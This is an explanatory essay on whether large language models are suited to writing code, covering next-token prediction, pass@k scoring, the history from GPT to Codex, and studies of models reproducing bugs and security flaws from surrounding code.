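# Are large language models suited to writing code? Their original design, their record and their failures

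## What does a language model do, and what does writing a program require?

A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that developers train on text until it predicts well how a text continues. The best-known ones (OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini) answer questions, translate, hold conversations and write software. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites an estimate that annualized spending on AI coding applications reached $34 billion by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025.

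Prediction and programming look like different jobs. A prediction can be slightly better or worse, but one wrong character can stop a program from running, so it is fair to ask whether prediction is any basis for programming.

### Predicting the next token

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice, models work in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a whole English word and sometimes only part of one. Words in other languages break into more pieces. The German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, for example, has 12 words and 27 tokens. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper on OpenAI's early coding model Codex, reports that a token vocabulary made for prose was inefficient for code,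 mainly because of how it encoded blank space, which Python programs use to mark their structure. Adding tokens for runs of spaces reduced the number of tokens needed for the same code by about 30%.

Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. In the textbook's example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the candidates include "all" at 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. Software generates text by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, appending it to the text and running the model again. If the draw gives "all", then "the" has a probability of 0.77 in the next round. This process can produce both poems and programs. It can also produce answers to questions, since answers tend to follow questions in the training text.

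A setting called the temperature controls how often the draw picks something other than the most probable token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.2, "all" rises from 0.44 to about 0.81 and "that" falls almost to zero; at T = 2, "all" drops to about 0.35 and the probabilities of the four candidates move closer together. At zero the software takes the most probable token every time. Because the draw is random, the same request can produce a working program on one try and a broken one on the next. Gunsilius and colleagues stress this, and also that the numbers inside the model do not change during use, so it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone feeds the old text back in.

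Those numbers, the parameters, come from training. Training uses text that already exists, so the right next token is always available for comparison. For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, takes the natural logarithm and flips the sign. The average over all N tokens is the training loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

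If the true text continues "all the", the two terms are −ln 0.44 = 0.82 and −ln 0.77 = 0.26, and the average is 0.54. Confident mistakes raise the loss much more, since a true token to which the model gave a probability of 0.01 contributes a term of 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to lower the loss.

Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text and code, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, they train it further on instructions paired with good responses, on human judgments of which response is better, and on tasks that a computer can mark automatically, such as code that has to pass tests. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says roughly that pretraining supplies the knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

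OpenAI published some unusually direct evidence of how a low loss relates to programming in November 2026, when it released the loss of its pretrained models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The post, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from the one simple process of pretraining. According to the summary in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026), the loss was roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen about seven times faster since, by about 0.156 a year.

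In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this chart despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and from models that reason before they answer. The exact values are somewhat uncertain, because the sample of code is small and the models do not all cut text into the same tokens. Still, two models with nearly the same loss can differ greatly in how well they program. The loss depends on how much probability a model gives to the code that someone wrote, and has no term for whether the code works.

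### What a program has to satisfy

A program is also text, but because a machine executes it, it must meet requirements that an essay doesn't. It must follow the syntax of its language, such as the rules about brackets, keywords and indentation. It must run properly, which means finishing without crashing and returning something. What it returns must also match a specification, a statement of what the program must do. A computer can check syntax from the text alone and can observe behaviour by running the program. Checking a program against its specification is harder, because the specification is separate from the program and may exist only in somebody's head.

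Chen and colleagues print eight attempts by Codex at a function that should report whether a number is prime. Three of the eight amount to this:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    for d in range(2, n):
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
    return True
```

The function tries every whole number from 2 up to n − 1 as a divisor. If one divides n evenly, n is not prime; if none does, the function returns True. The syntax is valid, the method is a textbook one, and the answers for 6, 101 and 13,441 are right. But when n = 1, there are no numbers to try, so the loop never runs and the function returns True. This is wrong, because 1 is not prime, and the request had listed that case among its examples. A fourth attempt searches more efficiently and includes comments explaining its logic, but makes the same mistake. A reader skimming this code would probably approve it. Of the remaining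 four attempts, three are correct and one is an empty placeholder.

Computer scientists wanted machines to write programs long before language models existed. Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program that satisfies a specification. The logician Alonzo Church posed an early version of the problem, for circuits, in 1957. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (2026) describes the traditional goal as systems that are "correct by construction", with a guarantee that they meet the specification. The value of such a guarantee depends on the form of the specification.

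Take a function f that returns the larger of two integers. In logic, the specification is that for all integers x and y,

$$f(x,y)\ge x,\quad f(x,y)\ge y,\quad\text{and}\quad f(x,y)=x \text{ or } f(x,y)=y.$$

The last condition is easy to forget, but without it a function that returns |x| + |y| would qualify. A specification like this covers infinitely many inputs, and proof software can check a candidate program against it. However, *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025) notes that writing the specification takes expertise in the particular problem. Finding a program that satisfies it is also hard. Purely symbolic methods struggle to scale, according to *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (2026).

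Tests are an easier kind of specification to write. Any programmer can write f(2, 5) = 5 and f(7, 1) = 7 in seconds, but these two tests leave nearly all of the function's behavior unspecified. A function that returns 5 when its first argument is 2, and 7 otherwise, passes both.

Anyone can also describe a program in ordinary language, such as "give me the bigger number". That description does not specify what should happen if one of the inputs is a word, or whether −9 counts as bigger than 3 when the numbers are movements on a bank account and the user cares about size. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) considers the ability to work from such loose descriptions the most important strength of language models, because older methods needed precise, machine-readable input. This is more convenient, but it gives up the guarantee of correctness, since proof software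 cannot check a program against a vague sentence. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* keeps the logical specification and pairs the model with a verifier, separate software that checks each output and can have the model try again. The model only proposes programs, and the assurance that they are correct comes from the verifier.

### Scoring code by running it

Researchers used to score generated code largely by its resemblance to a reference solution. This works badly because many different programs can do the same job, and a wrong program can differ from a right one by a single line, as the faulty prime function does. Chen and colleagues found that programs which behaved differently from the reference often resembled it more closely than programs which behaved the same. They argued for measuring functional correctness instead, by checking whether the code passes tests. Their test set, HumanEval,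 has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, so passing is decent evidence that a program is correct but doesn't prove it. The faulty prime function, for example, would have passed if its tests had left out the number 1.

Since sampling is random, one attempt says little about a model. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes the tests. If a single sample passes with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p, so Chen and colleagues generate a larger number n of samples for each problem, count the c that pass, and compute

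$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

then average over the problems. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain nothing but failures. Suppose that 3 of 10 samples pass and k is 5. There are 252 ways to pick 5 samples out of 10, and 21 ways to pick all 5 from the 7 failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917.

Putting 3/10 in place of p is simpler and gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832, but this method gives answers that are too low on average. It is equivalent to drawing the five programs from the ten with replacement, so the same failure can turn up twice. The first formula is unbiased. Any group of 5 samples is 5 independent attempts by the model, so its chance of including a success is exactly the quantity wanted, and averaging over all 252 groups leaves the expected value unchanged. The simpler method is biased because 3/10 is a noisy estimate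 of p and the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k bends downward, so guessing p too low reduces the result more than guessing it too high by the same amount raises it. The unbiased estimate of 0.917 may still be wrong for this particular problem. If p really were 0.3, then 0.832 would be exactly right. An unbiased formula is correct on average over many repetitions, which matters for comparing models fairly when researchers drew different numbers of samples.

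Large values of k can make a model look much better than it does on a single attempt. One HumanEval problem had a pass rate of 0.005 for a single Codex sample; with 100 samples, the chance of at least one success is about 39%. Raising the temperature also helps when many samples are drawn, because more varied attempts are more likely to include one that works. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single sample and 0.8 for 100. But someone then has to find the correct program among the samples. For a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions, Chen and colleagues report that a single sample solved 37.7% of the problems, and that among 100 samples the tests could find a correct one for 77.5%. Without the tests, choosing the sample with the highest average log probability per token solved 44.5%, so most of the benefit of the extra 99 samples depended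 on having the tests.

Newer products automate the trying and checking. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing code and executing programs. The harness is the software around the model that supplies those tools, its instructions and its memory. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites Anthropic's documentation, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The harness can affect a model's test score. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test of 50 tasks on which the same model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though those scores represent only one task and six tasks.

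### What "suited" can mean

Someone who asks whether language models are suited to writing code may be asking whether their designers built them for it. That depends on what the designers intended and what they put into the training data, but it does not fully settle whether the models can write code. Chen and colleagues note that OpenAI's general model GPT-3 could produce simple programs from descriptions, although nobody had explicitly trained it to generate code.

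Or the question may be whether the models can produce a correct program at all, even if it takes many attempts. Pass@k with a large k is a reasonable measure of this, and so is the record of an agent that can run its code and try again.

An employer thinking of letting a model work unsupervised wants to know whether it is reliable, which is a stricter test than whether it can produce a correct program at all. Only the program the model finally delivers counts, so pass@1 is the closer measure. Even pass@1 probably overstates reliability, since a benchmark provides a clear description and a set of tests, and much real work has neither. The gap between 77.5% and 37.7% is the gap between being able and being reliable, for one model on short exercises in 2021. How small it has to become depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A prime checker that is wrong about the number 1 may do no harm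 in a homework exercise, but a good deal of harm in software that other programs rely on.

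## Were language models built to write programs?

OpenAI did not build its early GPT models to write programs, and the papers that introduced them leave little doubt about it. But since at least 2016, some of the people behind those models had wanted a machine that could program. By July 2020, when the public learned that GPT-3 could produce code, OpenAI had already collected the training data for a model meant mainly for writing code.

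### Programs from proofs and from examples

Early attempts to make machines write programs did not use language models. In 1969, the computer scientist Cordell Green showed that a theorem prover, software that searches for logical proofs, could write simple programs. The user states as a theorem that every input has an output that meets the specification. If the proof shows how to construct that output from the input, the construction is a program. Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger worked on the same idea through the 1970s and published an influential version in 1980.

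Their method can derive the function that returns the larger of two integers x and y. The task is to prove that there is a number M with M ≥ x, M ≥ y, and either M = x or M = y. If M = x, then M ≥ x is trivially true and only x ≥ y remains to be shown, so x is a correct output whenever x ≥ y. By the same reasoning, y is a correct output whenever y ≥ x. At least one of these conditions holds for any two integers, which completes the proof, and the two cases give the program: if x < y, return y; otherwise return x. The program doesn't need testing because the proof covers every input, but someone has to write the specification in logic and, in Manna and Waldinger's framework, choose the proof rules by hand. Researchers derived programs for division, square roots and sorting this way, all of them far simpler than a web browser.

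Armando Solar-Lezama later made the search more automatic by splitting it between two pieces of software. A generator proposes a program that works on a small set of inputs, and a verifier either confirms that it works on all inputs or returns one on which it fails. The generator adds that input to the set and tries again. If the program is supposed to find the larger of two numbers, x and y, the generator might start with "return x", and the verifier would return x = 1 and y = 2.

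The most widely used product of this tradition doesn't require the user to write any logic. In 2011 Sumit Gulwani of Microsoft published the method behind FlashFill, which became a feature of the spreadsheet program Excel. Someone with a column of full names types "Lovelace, A." next to "Ada Lovelace", and the software searches a small language of text operations for a program that converts the full name into the typed version. It then runs that program on the rest of the column. Several programs usually fit one example, so the software can pick the wrong one, and the user corrects it by typing a second example.

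None of these systems needs to read millions of programs that people have written.

### What the transformer and the GPT models were for

The transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models, comes from machine translation. Earlier networks read a sentence one word at a time. Training was slow because each step depended on the previous one, and links between distant words were hard to learn. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) replaced word-by-word reading with attention. For each token, the network computes how much weight to give the other tokens and mixes in information from them accordingly, so linking distant tokens takes no more steps than linking neighbors.

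Vaswani and colleagues trained their model on about 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences and 36 million pairs of English and French ones. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones, it reached 28.4 for German, over 2 points above the best earlier system, and 41.8 for French, a record for a single model. The only other task they tested was parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of English sentences. The model's direct links between distant tokens are also useful for code, where a line may depend on a variable defined hundreds of lines earlier, but they argued for their design by citing translation quality and training speed.

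OpenAI's interest in prediction had a different origin, which Murati (2022) describes from inside the company in *Language & Coding Creativity*. In 2017 three OpenAI researchers, including Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever, trained an older kind of network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its artificial neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although the researchers had given the network no information about sentiment. This suggested that a network might have to learn some understanding of language to predict text very well, and the transformer gave OpenAI a more powerful network for testing that idea.

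The result was the first GPT, in 2018, which Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They wanted to get around a shortage of labeled data, meaning examples that people have marked with the right answer. They pretrained the model on plain text and then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for one task. For the plain text, they used more than 7,000 unpublished books, in genres such as adventure, fantasy and romance, because books contain long continuous passages. The tests were all about language, and included judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences mean the same thing, which answer to a question about a passage is right, and whether a film review is favorable. The model beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks. The choice of fiction as training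 text suggests that the model was not meant to write programs.

The aim became much broader with GPT-2. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) wanted one system that could do many tasks without special training for each, and they tried not to assume what those tasks would be. They gathered the pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a net score of at least 3, about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. They reasoned that people on the web demonstrate tasks all the time without meaning to. For example, a journalist quotes a French politician and adds a translation, and a model that predicts the translation well has learned something about translating.

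GPT-2's ability to translate French surprised its developers, and something similar later happened with code. They had deliberately removed pages that were not in English from the training data, and a check found only about 10 megabytes of French left, some 500 times less than researchers normally used to train translation systems. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 BLEU from French into English. That is poor compared with the 33.5 scored by the best system trained without paired translations, but far better than one would expect when its developers had tried to exclude French.

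OpenAI had not tried to keep code out of GPT-2's training data. Its notes on the model list GitHub, where programmers store and share code, among the fifteen web domains that supplied the most text. Radford and colleagues tested the model on reading comprehension, summarization, translation, factual questions and several kinds of word prediction, but not on programming. They thought that without further training the model was still far from usable in practice.

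GPT-3 used the same idea as GPT-2, but with 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) set out to show that a large enough model can learn a task from an instruction or a few worked examples ("few-shot") in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. Filtered web pages made up about 60% of the training mix, a newer version of the Reddit collection 22%, books 16% and English Wikipedia 3%. The mix included no separate collection of code.

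Brown and colleagues did not test GPT-3 on programming either. They used more than two dozen existing sets of language problems and added their own tests of arithmetic, scrambled words, analogies from a college entrance exam, made-up vocabulary, grammar correction and fake news articles. The arithmetic and the scrambled words come closest to computation. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers perfectly and three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time, but five-digit numbers only about one time in ten. Reversing a word takes one short expression in Python, `word[::-1]`, but GPT-3 restored fewer than 1 in 200 words that were spelled backwards.

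"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, lists "code and writing auto-completion" first among the beneficial applications of language models. The researchers therefore expected people to use such models for programming, at least to finish lines that a programmer had begun. They also doubted that prediction alone could take the models much further. Useful systems, they wrote, "might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions", and they suggested, among other things, further training with rewards. This describes the later coding agents fairly well, although the paper contains no measurements of coding ability.

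### Who wanted a model that could program

In July 2016, two years before the first GPT, OpenAI published a list of four problems and invited machine-learning experts to apply to work on them. The second was to build an agent that wins online programming competitions. In *Special projects*, Sutskever, Amodei and Altman (2016) gave their reason in one sentence, saying that a program able to write other programs would obviously be very powerful. Sutskever later co-authored all three GPT papers and the Codex paper, and Amodei co-authored all of these except the first GPT paper.

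The list shows that OpenAI's leaders wanted a machine that programs, but it is weak evidence that they thought of GPT as the way to get one. The post doesn't mention language models or text prediction, and researchers in 2016 mostly used the word "agent" for systems that learned by trial and error, often in games. GPT was also trained on novels, which would be an odd choice if it was meant to lead to a machine that programs.

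Outside OpenAI, the programmer Jacob Jackson connected the two ideas in July 2019, when he released a version of TabNine based on GPT-2's design and trained on files from GitHub. TabNine was his autocompletion tool, which suggests how to finish the line a programmer is typing. A web developer who had used it for about a year wrote in *Fun with GPT-3* (2020) that he could no longer imagine life without it. It completed whole lines and learned from repetition in his own files. Chen and colleagues later ran Tabnine's largest free model on HumanEval, where it solved 2.6% of the problems with a single sample and 7.6% with 100 samples. A tool can save a lot of typing even if it is bad at writing whole functions from a description. Academic and corporate researchers were also adapting training methods for ordinary text to code, and Chen and colleagues cite two of the resulting models, CodeBERT and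 PyMT5, both from 2020.

In May 2020, Sam Altman showed a language model that OpenAI had trained on code from GitHub during a presentation at Build, Microsoft's annual conference for software developers. Given the first line of a Python function and an English description of what it should do, the model wrote the rest. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper about a week later, so it had shown a model trained specifically to write code before outsiders could discover the same ability in GPT-3.

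### The demos of July 2020

The demonstration at Build caused much less excitement than what followed. OpenAI let outsiders use GPT-3 through an API, a service that let their own software send text to the model and get a continuation back. Over the summer, OpenAI admitted more people from a waiting list, and they posted what they had made.

*GPT-3 demos* (2020), a round-up of the first month of demos in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, lists code first. Sharif Shameem built a layout generator. The user described a web page's layout in English, GPT-3 wrote it in JSX, a notation web developers use to describe what appears on a page, and Shameem's software displayed the result. He soon got GPT-3 to produce small working applications in React, a popular toolkit for interactive web pages. Harley Turan generated pieces of such pages from variable names alone, and Sonny Lazuardi built something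 similar into the design program Figma. Other users had GPT-3 turn ordinary English into Bash terminal commands.

Shameem did not have to train anything. The usual method was to put a few descriptions paired with code into the prompt, add a new description and let the model continue the pattern, as one would to get it to answer trivia questions. Code did not stand out much at the time. The same newsletter also shows GPT-3 writing poems about Richard Feynman, songs about Harry Potter in the style of Taylor Swift, legal complaints about moldy apartments, and invented facts about whales.

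The developer who loved TabNine wrote in *Fun with GPT-3* that he had seen a video of Shameem's demo and might soon be out of a job if this worked too well. He had also tried GPT-3 himself, asking it to imitate an expert on Django, the Python toolkit he worked with. It produced what he called "Python-ish code" with explanations in between, and he judged the answer far from accurate. Shameem's demo seems to have impressed him more than his own result.

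### From GPT-3 to Codex

GPT-3's ability to write code surprised people inside OpenAI too, but earlier. Chen and colleagues saw it write simple programs from docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers put at the top of a function, and guessed that a specialized model could do much better. They do not say when they first saw this, but they collected their data in May 2020, so Shameem's demos two months later cannot have prompted the decision to gather code on a large scale.

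The data came from 54 million public repositories (project folders) on GitHub, which contained 179 gigabytes of distinct Python files smaller than a megabyte. The researchers removed files that a program had probably generated, files with very long lines, and files with few letters or digits. The remaining 159 gigabytes was about four times the size of GPT-2's whole training set. The researchers took GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters and trained them on 100 billion tokens of this code.

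Codex's developers expected that starting from models that already knew English would help, since the test problems are described in English. Those models learned faster, but to the developers' surprise they ended up no better than models trained from scratch. The developers suggest that the collection of code may have been so large that the head start stopped mattering. Python files also contain a lot of English in docstrings, comments and variable names, so a model trained from scratch can learn a good deal of English from them. Either way, it is a little misleading to think of Codex as a model of English prose that was later taught to program, because training on Python alone would have produced much the same model.

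Codex still worked by continuing text. The prompt for a HumanEval problem was the function's first line and its docstring, and the model wrote what came next. It would have kept writing more of the file after finishing the function, so the researchers' software stopped it as soon as it started another function, a class or a comment at the left margin.

The 164 problems were new, because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which contained solutions to older exercises. Some are very easy. Codex had a 90% chance of correctly writing a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, but only a 17% chance for one that adds up the odd numbers in even positions in a list. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with a single sample for each, and Chen and colleagues report a score of 0% for GPT-3.

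They also tested GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two openly available models whose makers had used a mixed collection of text with 8% code from GitHub. The scores suggest that exposure to code mattered more than size:

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Solved with one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 billion | web pages and books | 0% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | mixed, 8% GitHub code | 6.4% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | mixed, 8% GitHub code | 11.4% |
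| Codex | 300 million | Python from GitHub | 13.2% |
| Codex | 12 billion | Python from GitHub | 28.8% |

The smaller Codex beat a GPT model forty times its size. This is not a controlled experiment, because the models differ in other ways, but general skill with language probably doesn't explain most of Codex's performance.

GPT-3 scored zero on HumanEval even though people had been using it to build web applications, probably partly because the GPT model in the published comparison had 12 billion parameters, while the full GPT-3 had 175 billion. The tasks also differed enough that a model could be good enough for one and hopeless at the other. Shameem's users could look at a page and see whether it was roughly what they had asked for, and a button slightly out of place did no harm. HumanEval gives the model a description of a function, then runs the function it writes on inputs with exact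 answers.

GitHub, which Microsoft had bought in 2018, launched Copilot as a limited preview on June 29, 2021, about a week before the Codex paper came out. Copilot runs inside the programmer's editor and suggests the next line or a whole function in grey text, which the programmer can accept with one key or ignore. A separate production version of Codex supplied the suggestions. Chen and colleagues plainly had this kind of use in mind, because they discuss how to choose one suggestion for a user who has written no tests and does not want to read a hundred candidates. Copilot launched thirteen months after the data was collected.

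### Why expectations ran ahead of the design

The demos misled people in large part because they were genuine. GPT-3 could write some code because its training text contained some. Programming tutorials and question-and-answer sites often describe a task in English and then give the code, which is the pattern the demos relied on. Code is also more predictable than most text, so a model can learn a lot from a modest amount of it.

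Observers at the time tended to credit size instead. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop about GPT-3, participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a bigger model and more data. But the training text had grown from 40 gigabytes to 570, and more web text includes more code, so "more data" partly meant more code to learn from. Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in a prompt or recognizes one that it met in training, and they thought the answer might differ from task to task. Recognition seems the likelier explanation for familiar web layouts, and if so, GPT-3 would be expected to have trouble with unfamiliar programs.

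OpenAI had also advertised its model as general, and people reasonably believed this. If a model could translate, answer questions and write verse without special training for any of them, making a working web page seemed like just another task it could do. The GPT-3 paper could not correct this impression because it reported no programming score. For a year the main public evidence was a stream of short videos, posted by people who had every reason to show the attempts that worked. The newsletter's author said openly that he had picked some of the coolest. HumanEval gave a much less impressive result in July 2021, but GitHub had already opened its limited preview of Copilot, and a product from the world's largest host of code made it look as though programming had been the plan all along. The bolder forecasts about the end of programming came later.

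Programming was incidental to the transformer, the first GPT and GPT-2. OpenAI foresaw that GPT-3 would be used for it, but did not train the model specifically for programming or measure that ability in the paper. The first OpenAI model known to have been built for programming is the one Altman showed in May 2020, and Codex is the first with a published account of how the company built it. TabNine's model, from 2019, preceded both. It is therefore roughly right to say that GPT-3 was not meant to write code, but this is not true of any later model that a company deliberately trained to do so.

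## How can predicting the next token produce a working program?

Codex learned to write working programs by predicting the next token, though its training included no signal of whether a program worked. This was possible because GitHub holds an enormous amount of code, most of that code follows familiar patterns, and programmers often say in a comment what a piece of code is for just before they write it. The same training explains some mistakes that a good human programmer would be unlikely to make.

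### Code repeats itself

In 2012, Hindle, Barr and colleagues asked in *On the Naturalness of Software* whether statistical methods made for English would also work on programs. They used n-gram models, which rely mainly on counting. A 4-gram model estimates the probability of each possible next token from how often it followed the previous three tokens in the training text. If `i`, `=` and `0` occur in a row 1,000 times and a semicolon follows 900 times, the model gives the semicolon a probability of about 0.9.

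They fitted such models to ten Java projects, with the comments removed, and to a large collection of English prose. Each time, they held back a tenth of the lines and measured how well the model predicted them. Their measure, cross-entropy, is the average loss that developers use in training today, expressed in bits (using base-2 logarithms). For English, it was about 10 bits per token with a model that ignored context and just under 8 with models that used more context. For Java, it was much lower, under 2 bits in some cases. Eight bits of uncertainty is like choosing among 256 equally likely tokens, while two bits is like choosing among four.

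Java's strict grammar does not fully explain why its code is predictable. Hindle and colleagues fitted a model to each of ten projects and tested it on the other nine. If grammar explained everything, each model should have done as well on the other projects as on its own, but it always did worse. Each project has its own vocabulary and habits, which the models had learned. A suggestion tool built on the same idea guessed about half of the tokens that were not Java keywords.

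The comparison probably overstates a little how much more predictable code is than English, because the English came from many authors and periods, while each Java model was tested on unseen lines from the same project it was trained on. Still, if a method that looks only a few tokens back can predict so much of a program, a good part of programming must be routine.

### From a description to a program

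An n-gram model can complete `for(i=0;i<10` with `;i++){`, but it has no way to work out what the loop is for. The purpose may stand in a comment hundreds of tokens earlier. A transformer can use that comment, and training rewards it for doing so. Take this function:

```python
def last_word(s):
    """Return the last word of s, in capitals."""
    return s.split()[-1].upper()
```

After the docstring, `return` is a fairly safe guess, and so is `s`, the function's only input. The next few tokens depend on the English. "Word" makes `split()` likely, because Python programmers usually use it to cut a sentence into words. "Last" makes `-1` likely as the position, whereas "first" would have made it `0`. "In capitals" leads to `upper()`. A model that ignored the docstring would have to spread its probability over everything one can do with a string, so its loss on these tokens would be high. Over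 millions of such functions, the easiest way to lower the loss is to learn how descriptions relate to code.

In symbols, if d is the description and the program consists of the tokens t₁ to t_N, the model's probability for the whole program is

$$p(\text{program}\mid d)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(t_i\mid d,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

Sampling a program from this distribution is already a kind of program synthesis. The English sentence is the specification, and the method needs no hand-written search procedure or logical rules, but the resulting program has not been checked.

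### How a low loss can hide a wrong program

Suppose that a function has 60 tokens. For 58 of them the surrounding code leaves almost no choice, and the model gives the right token a probability of 0.999. The other two tokens decide what the function does. One might be the choice between `<` and `<=`, the other whether a count starts at 0 or at 1, and for each of these the model gives the right token a probability of 0.7. The numbers are invented for illustration. The average loss is about 0.013, which corresponds to a typical probability of 98.7% per token and looks excellent. But the chance that all 60 tokens come out right is

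$$0.999^{58}\times 0.7^{2}\approx 0.46,$$

so more than half of the time the function is wrong.

A second function could have the same probabilities, but with two uncertain tokens that only introduce variable names, such as `total` or `result`. Either name works as long as the model keeps using it, so the model writes this function correctly about 94% of the time. The loss is 0.013 for both functions because it weights every token equally, whether the token is a comparison that determines the answer or a variable name that doesn't affect it.

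Always choosing the most probable token would get the comparison in the first function right, because the correct token has a probability of 0.7 and no alternative can be more likely. But if the model gave 0.7 to the wrong comparison, the function would be wrong every time.

Codex's results are consistent with this. Resemblance to a reference solution did not distinguish its correct programs from its incorrect ones, and the model's own probabilities were also an unreliable guide. Chen and colleagues found that average log probability per token helped somewhat in choosing among samples, but that picking the program with the highest total log probability, the one to which the model assigned the highest overall probability, could do slightly worse than choosing at random. This is probably partly because each additional token lowers the total, which favors short programs whether or not they work.

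One of their examples shows what such a failure looks like. The docstring asked for a function of four numbers, x, y, z and w, that adds 3 to y, subtracts 4 from both x and w, and returns the product of all four. Codex wrote this:

```python
t = y + 3
u = x - 4
v = z * w
return v
```

Every line is valid Python and looks like a reasonable step towards the answer. But the code never subtracts 4 from w, and it returns the product of only two of the numbers.

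### Continuing somebody else's bugs

Public code contains many bugs, and a model that predicts it accurately has to predict the bugs too. A programmer who has made one careless mistake in a file has probably made others, so an early bug is evidence that more will follow. Chen and colleagues therefore expected Codex to continue bad code with more bad code, even when it could write better code.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" tested whether bugs in a prompt lead Codex to write worse code. The researchers took 30 HumanEval problems and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each, such as a count that is off by one or a single mistyped character. They then gave Codex new problems from the same set, each after three solved examples that were either correct or buggy. Codex solved fewer problems after the buggy examples, and the difference grew with model size. Telling it to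 write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

A better predictor should be better at detecting what kind of file it is completing, and should match the quality of that file more closely. This would explain why the effect grows with model size. If the buggy examples had merely made the task harder, one would expect a better model to be affected less. Chen and colleagues considered whether the buggy prompts were simply too unlike the model's training data, but thought this unlikely because GitHub is full of code that runs and gives wrong answers.

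Later experiments found related problems in other models. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, changed an operator in the unfinished function that the model had to complete. A single change cut the pass rate of CodeGen-2B, a small open model, by more than half. This test is somewhat different because the model has to work around the problem or repair it, so even a model with no tendency to imitate errors might fail.

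Models can also reproduce a bug that is not in the prompt. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, collected 546 old bugs from open-source Java projects, gave seven models the code just before each faulty line, and had them write the next line. On average, the models produced about as many buggy lines as correct ones, and 44% of the buggy lines were identical to the historical mistake. For GPT-4o the share was 83%. On a newer collection of bugs, which were less likely to be in its training data, its share works out to about 21%. The two collections differ in other ways, but GPT-4o had probably memorized many of the older bugs. Other matches may be mistakes that are easy to make at that point in the code.

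The closest repeat of the Codex experiment on the models of 2026 concerns security flaws. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed part of a function from real C and C++ projects and had five coding agents fill the gap. They chose places where the original code had once let the program read or write memory it should not touch. They prepared two versions of each project that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check. They then built each project and ran it on an input known to trigger the flaw.

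All five agents wrote less secure code when the similar code was insecure, with the share of secure solutions falling by an average of 35.4 percentage points. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%, although the task was the same. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code reduced the difference but did not eliminate it for any agent, much as with Codex five years earlier. The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases when the researchers asked them to check their own vulnerable code for bugs, so the main explanation is not that they can't recognize such flaws.

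The original objective doesn't fully explain this, because these models have had a great deal of further training and programmers usually want new code to match the code around it. Surrounding code can also improve the results. In a separate set of tasks, Sun and colleagues had three of the agents write a web application from scratch next to unrelated applications. Insecure neighboring applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

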